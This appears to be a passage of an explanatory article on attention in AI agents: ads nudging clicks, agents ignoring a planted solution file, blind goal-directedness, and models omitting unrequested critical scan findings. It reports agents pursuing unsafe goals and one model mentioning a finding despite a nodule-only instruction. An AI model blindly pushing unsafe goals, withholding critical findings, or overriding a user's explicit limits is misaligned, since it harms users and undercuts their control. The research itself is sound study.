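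These effects resemble what designers have found in people, who also tend to look at large, colourful items near the top of a page and ignore sidebars. But Yu and colleagues took the human results from other studies and did not test people on these pages. Conspicuousness also doesn't explain all the results. A green background raised the rate of the small model GLM-4.1V from 28 to 77 percent, while one shade of purple lowered it to 6 percent.

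A click also reflects a decision, whereas capture in people concerns where the eyes go. Yu and colleagues checked how often the agents' written reasoning mentioned the item, which is a closer measure of what they noticed. GLM-4.1V mentioned it in 41 percent of runs with the original background and 40 percent with the green one, although its clicks on the item nearly tripled with the green background. This looks more like a nudge to the model's choice than capture of its attention, though written reasoning is an incomplete record.

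Text mattered more than pictures. Blurring the product photograph rarely reduced clicks, while blurring the whole card, including its text, reduced them in nearly every setting. Similarly, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review of models that combine text with images, sound or movement, describes an experiment in which ten models followed the text when it contradicted the image. This pattern depends on training, though, as the same review found that models trained to control robots tend to do the reverse and neglect their written instructions.

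Models therefore respond most reliably to wording, signs that something is relevant, and buttons for available actions, but they also share some of people's visual preferences. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026) mention related work in which researchers edited images to shift models' choices and found that the edits also influenced people.

### Missing what nobody asked about

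An agent that ignored everything outside its instructions would be safe from adverts but would also miss a warning or a better way to do the job. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested this by placing a task's complete solution where the agent was likely to come across it. In coding and terminal tasks, the solution was in a file called "solution.sh" in the working directory. In AppWorld, where agents manage things like email and calendars through typed commands, the help page listed a command that returned the solution.

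| Test | Runs in which the agent saw the solution (%) | Runs in which it opened or used the solution (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, varied terminal tasks | 79–81 | 37–50 |
| SWE-Bench, repairs to software | 53–98 | 6–17 |
| AppWorld, everyday digital tasks | over 90 | 0.3–6 |

Engländer and colleagues had another model read the agents' reasoning after they came across the solution, and it found no case where an agent suspected a trap. In 78 percent of the AppWorld runs where the open model gpt-oss-120b saw the command but didn't use it, the model never mentioned the solution. In another 21 percent, it mentioned the command and moved on. In one run, it listed "solution" among the available apps, between "simple_note" and "splitwise", and went straight to the phone app. Renaming the file with an instruction to read it first didn't help.

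Another innocent explanation is that using a ready-made answer looks like cheating, and training could have taught the models to leave such files alone without writing down a reason. This explanation doesn't fit Terminal-Bench very well, because the prompt there told agents to investigate all the files they found. The agents could also use the solution when they had to. When the task told gpt-oss-120b to run the file, it did so in 95 percent of runs.

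A reminder had a smaller effect. When the software prompted gpt-oss-120b, just after it had come across the file, to consider whether anything it had seen might be relevant, the share of runs in which it used the file rose from 37 to 53 percent. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest also increased the share, from 11 to 37 percent. With a special editing tool on SWE-Bench, gpt-oss-120b completed more tasks but used the solution less often. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with such a tool apply it out of habit before looking around, which is close to pattern continuation.

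*Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) describes a related failure in agents that operate a computer, which the researchers call blind goal-directedness. The agent keeps pursuing its goal when it should have noticed a problem, such as a contradiction in the goal or a context that makes the request unsafe. This is the opposite of distraction, because the agent stays focused on its goal. Across 90 tasks, nine models showed this behavior in 80.8 percent of cases on average. The tasks were designed to provoke it, so the rate in ordinary work is probably much lower.

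### A gorilla in the X-ray

The basketball film with the gorilla suggests a more direct test, and one experiment tried a version of it on radiologists. While searching a chest scan for lung nodules, 83 percent of them failed to report a picture of a gorilla in the scan, although many had looked straight at it. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) cites this result and describes a similar test of AI models.

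Shin put a yellow star or a faint disc on chest images and asked four models to count the pairs of ribs. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini never mentioned the star. Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned it in 50 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 54 percent. When Shin asked the same models to describe everything in the image, including anything unexpected or artificial, they reported the star in 79 to 96 percent of cases. Some of this difference comes from the wording of the second prompt, which suggests there is something to find. GPT-4o also reported an artificial object in 36 percent of images that had none.

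A second test used written descriptions of scans, each with a nodule and a life-threatening problem that the question didn't mention. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the life-threatening problem in 8 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported it in 48 percent. When asked for all significant findings, both models reported it almost every time. GPT-5 also left out the life-threatening problem in all nine usable comparisons.

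Shin argues that following instructions doesn't explain the result away, since people also miss the gorilla because they were told to count passes. But this overlooks that Simons and Chabris asked their observers afterwards whether they had seen anything unusual, whereas nobody asked Shin's models this after they counted the ribs. The models may have registered the star and left it out because they weren't asked about it.

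The results for Claude Opus 4.8 support that reading. It reported the dangerous finding in 96 percent of cases, even when the prompt forbade it to mention anything except nodules. In one answer it described "a critical finding that I can't ethically ignore despite the nodule-only request". If other models can also detect the finding but leave it out, they are misjudging what the user needs.

Workload also affects models differently from people. People notice the gorilla less often when the counting gets harder. When Shin increased the number of questions about the nodule from one to three, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from never reporting the other problem to reporting it in 88 percent of cases. Its answers had become longer, which left more room for other findings. The OpenAI models never reported the other problem, even with three questions.

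A second model can act as a safeguard. Shin had Claude Sonnet 4.6 check each of GPT-4o Mini's reports against the original description for omissions. It caught the missing finding in all 24 cases. It also raised false alarms in three of 24 matched cases that contained nothing dangerous.

The evidence on inattentional blindness in agents is still thin. Shin used single prompts and a small set of images, and Engländer and colleagues used typed commands. Neither tested an agent on a changing screen where something unexpected appeared and then disappeared. Even in a better experiment, a model could examine the image again once the final question mentioned something unusual, whereas viewers of the gorilla film answer from memory. The model's answer therefore wouldn't show what it had noticed while counting. Researchers could remove the image before asking, or look for signs of the star in the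 model's internal vectors while it counts.
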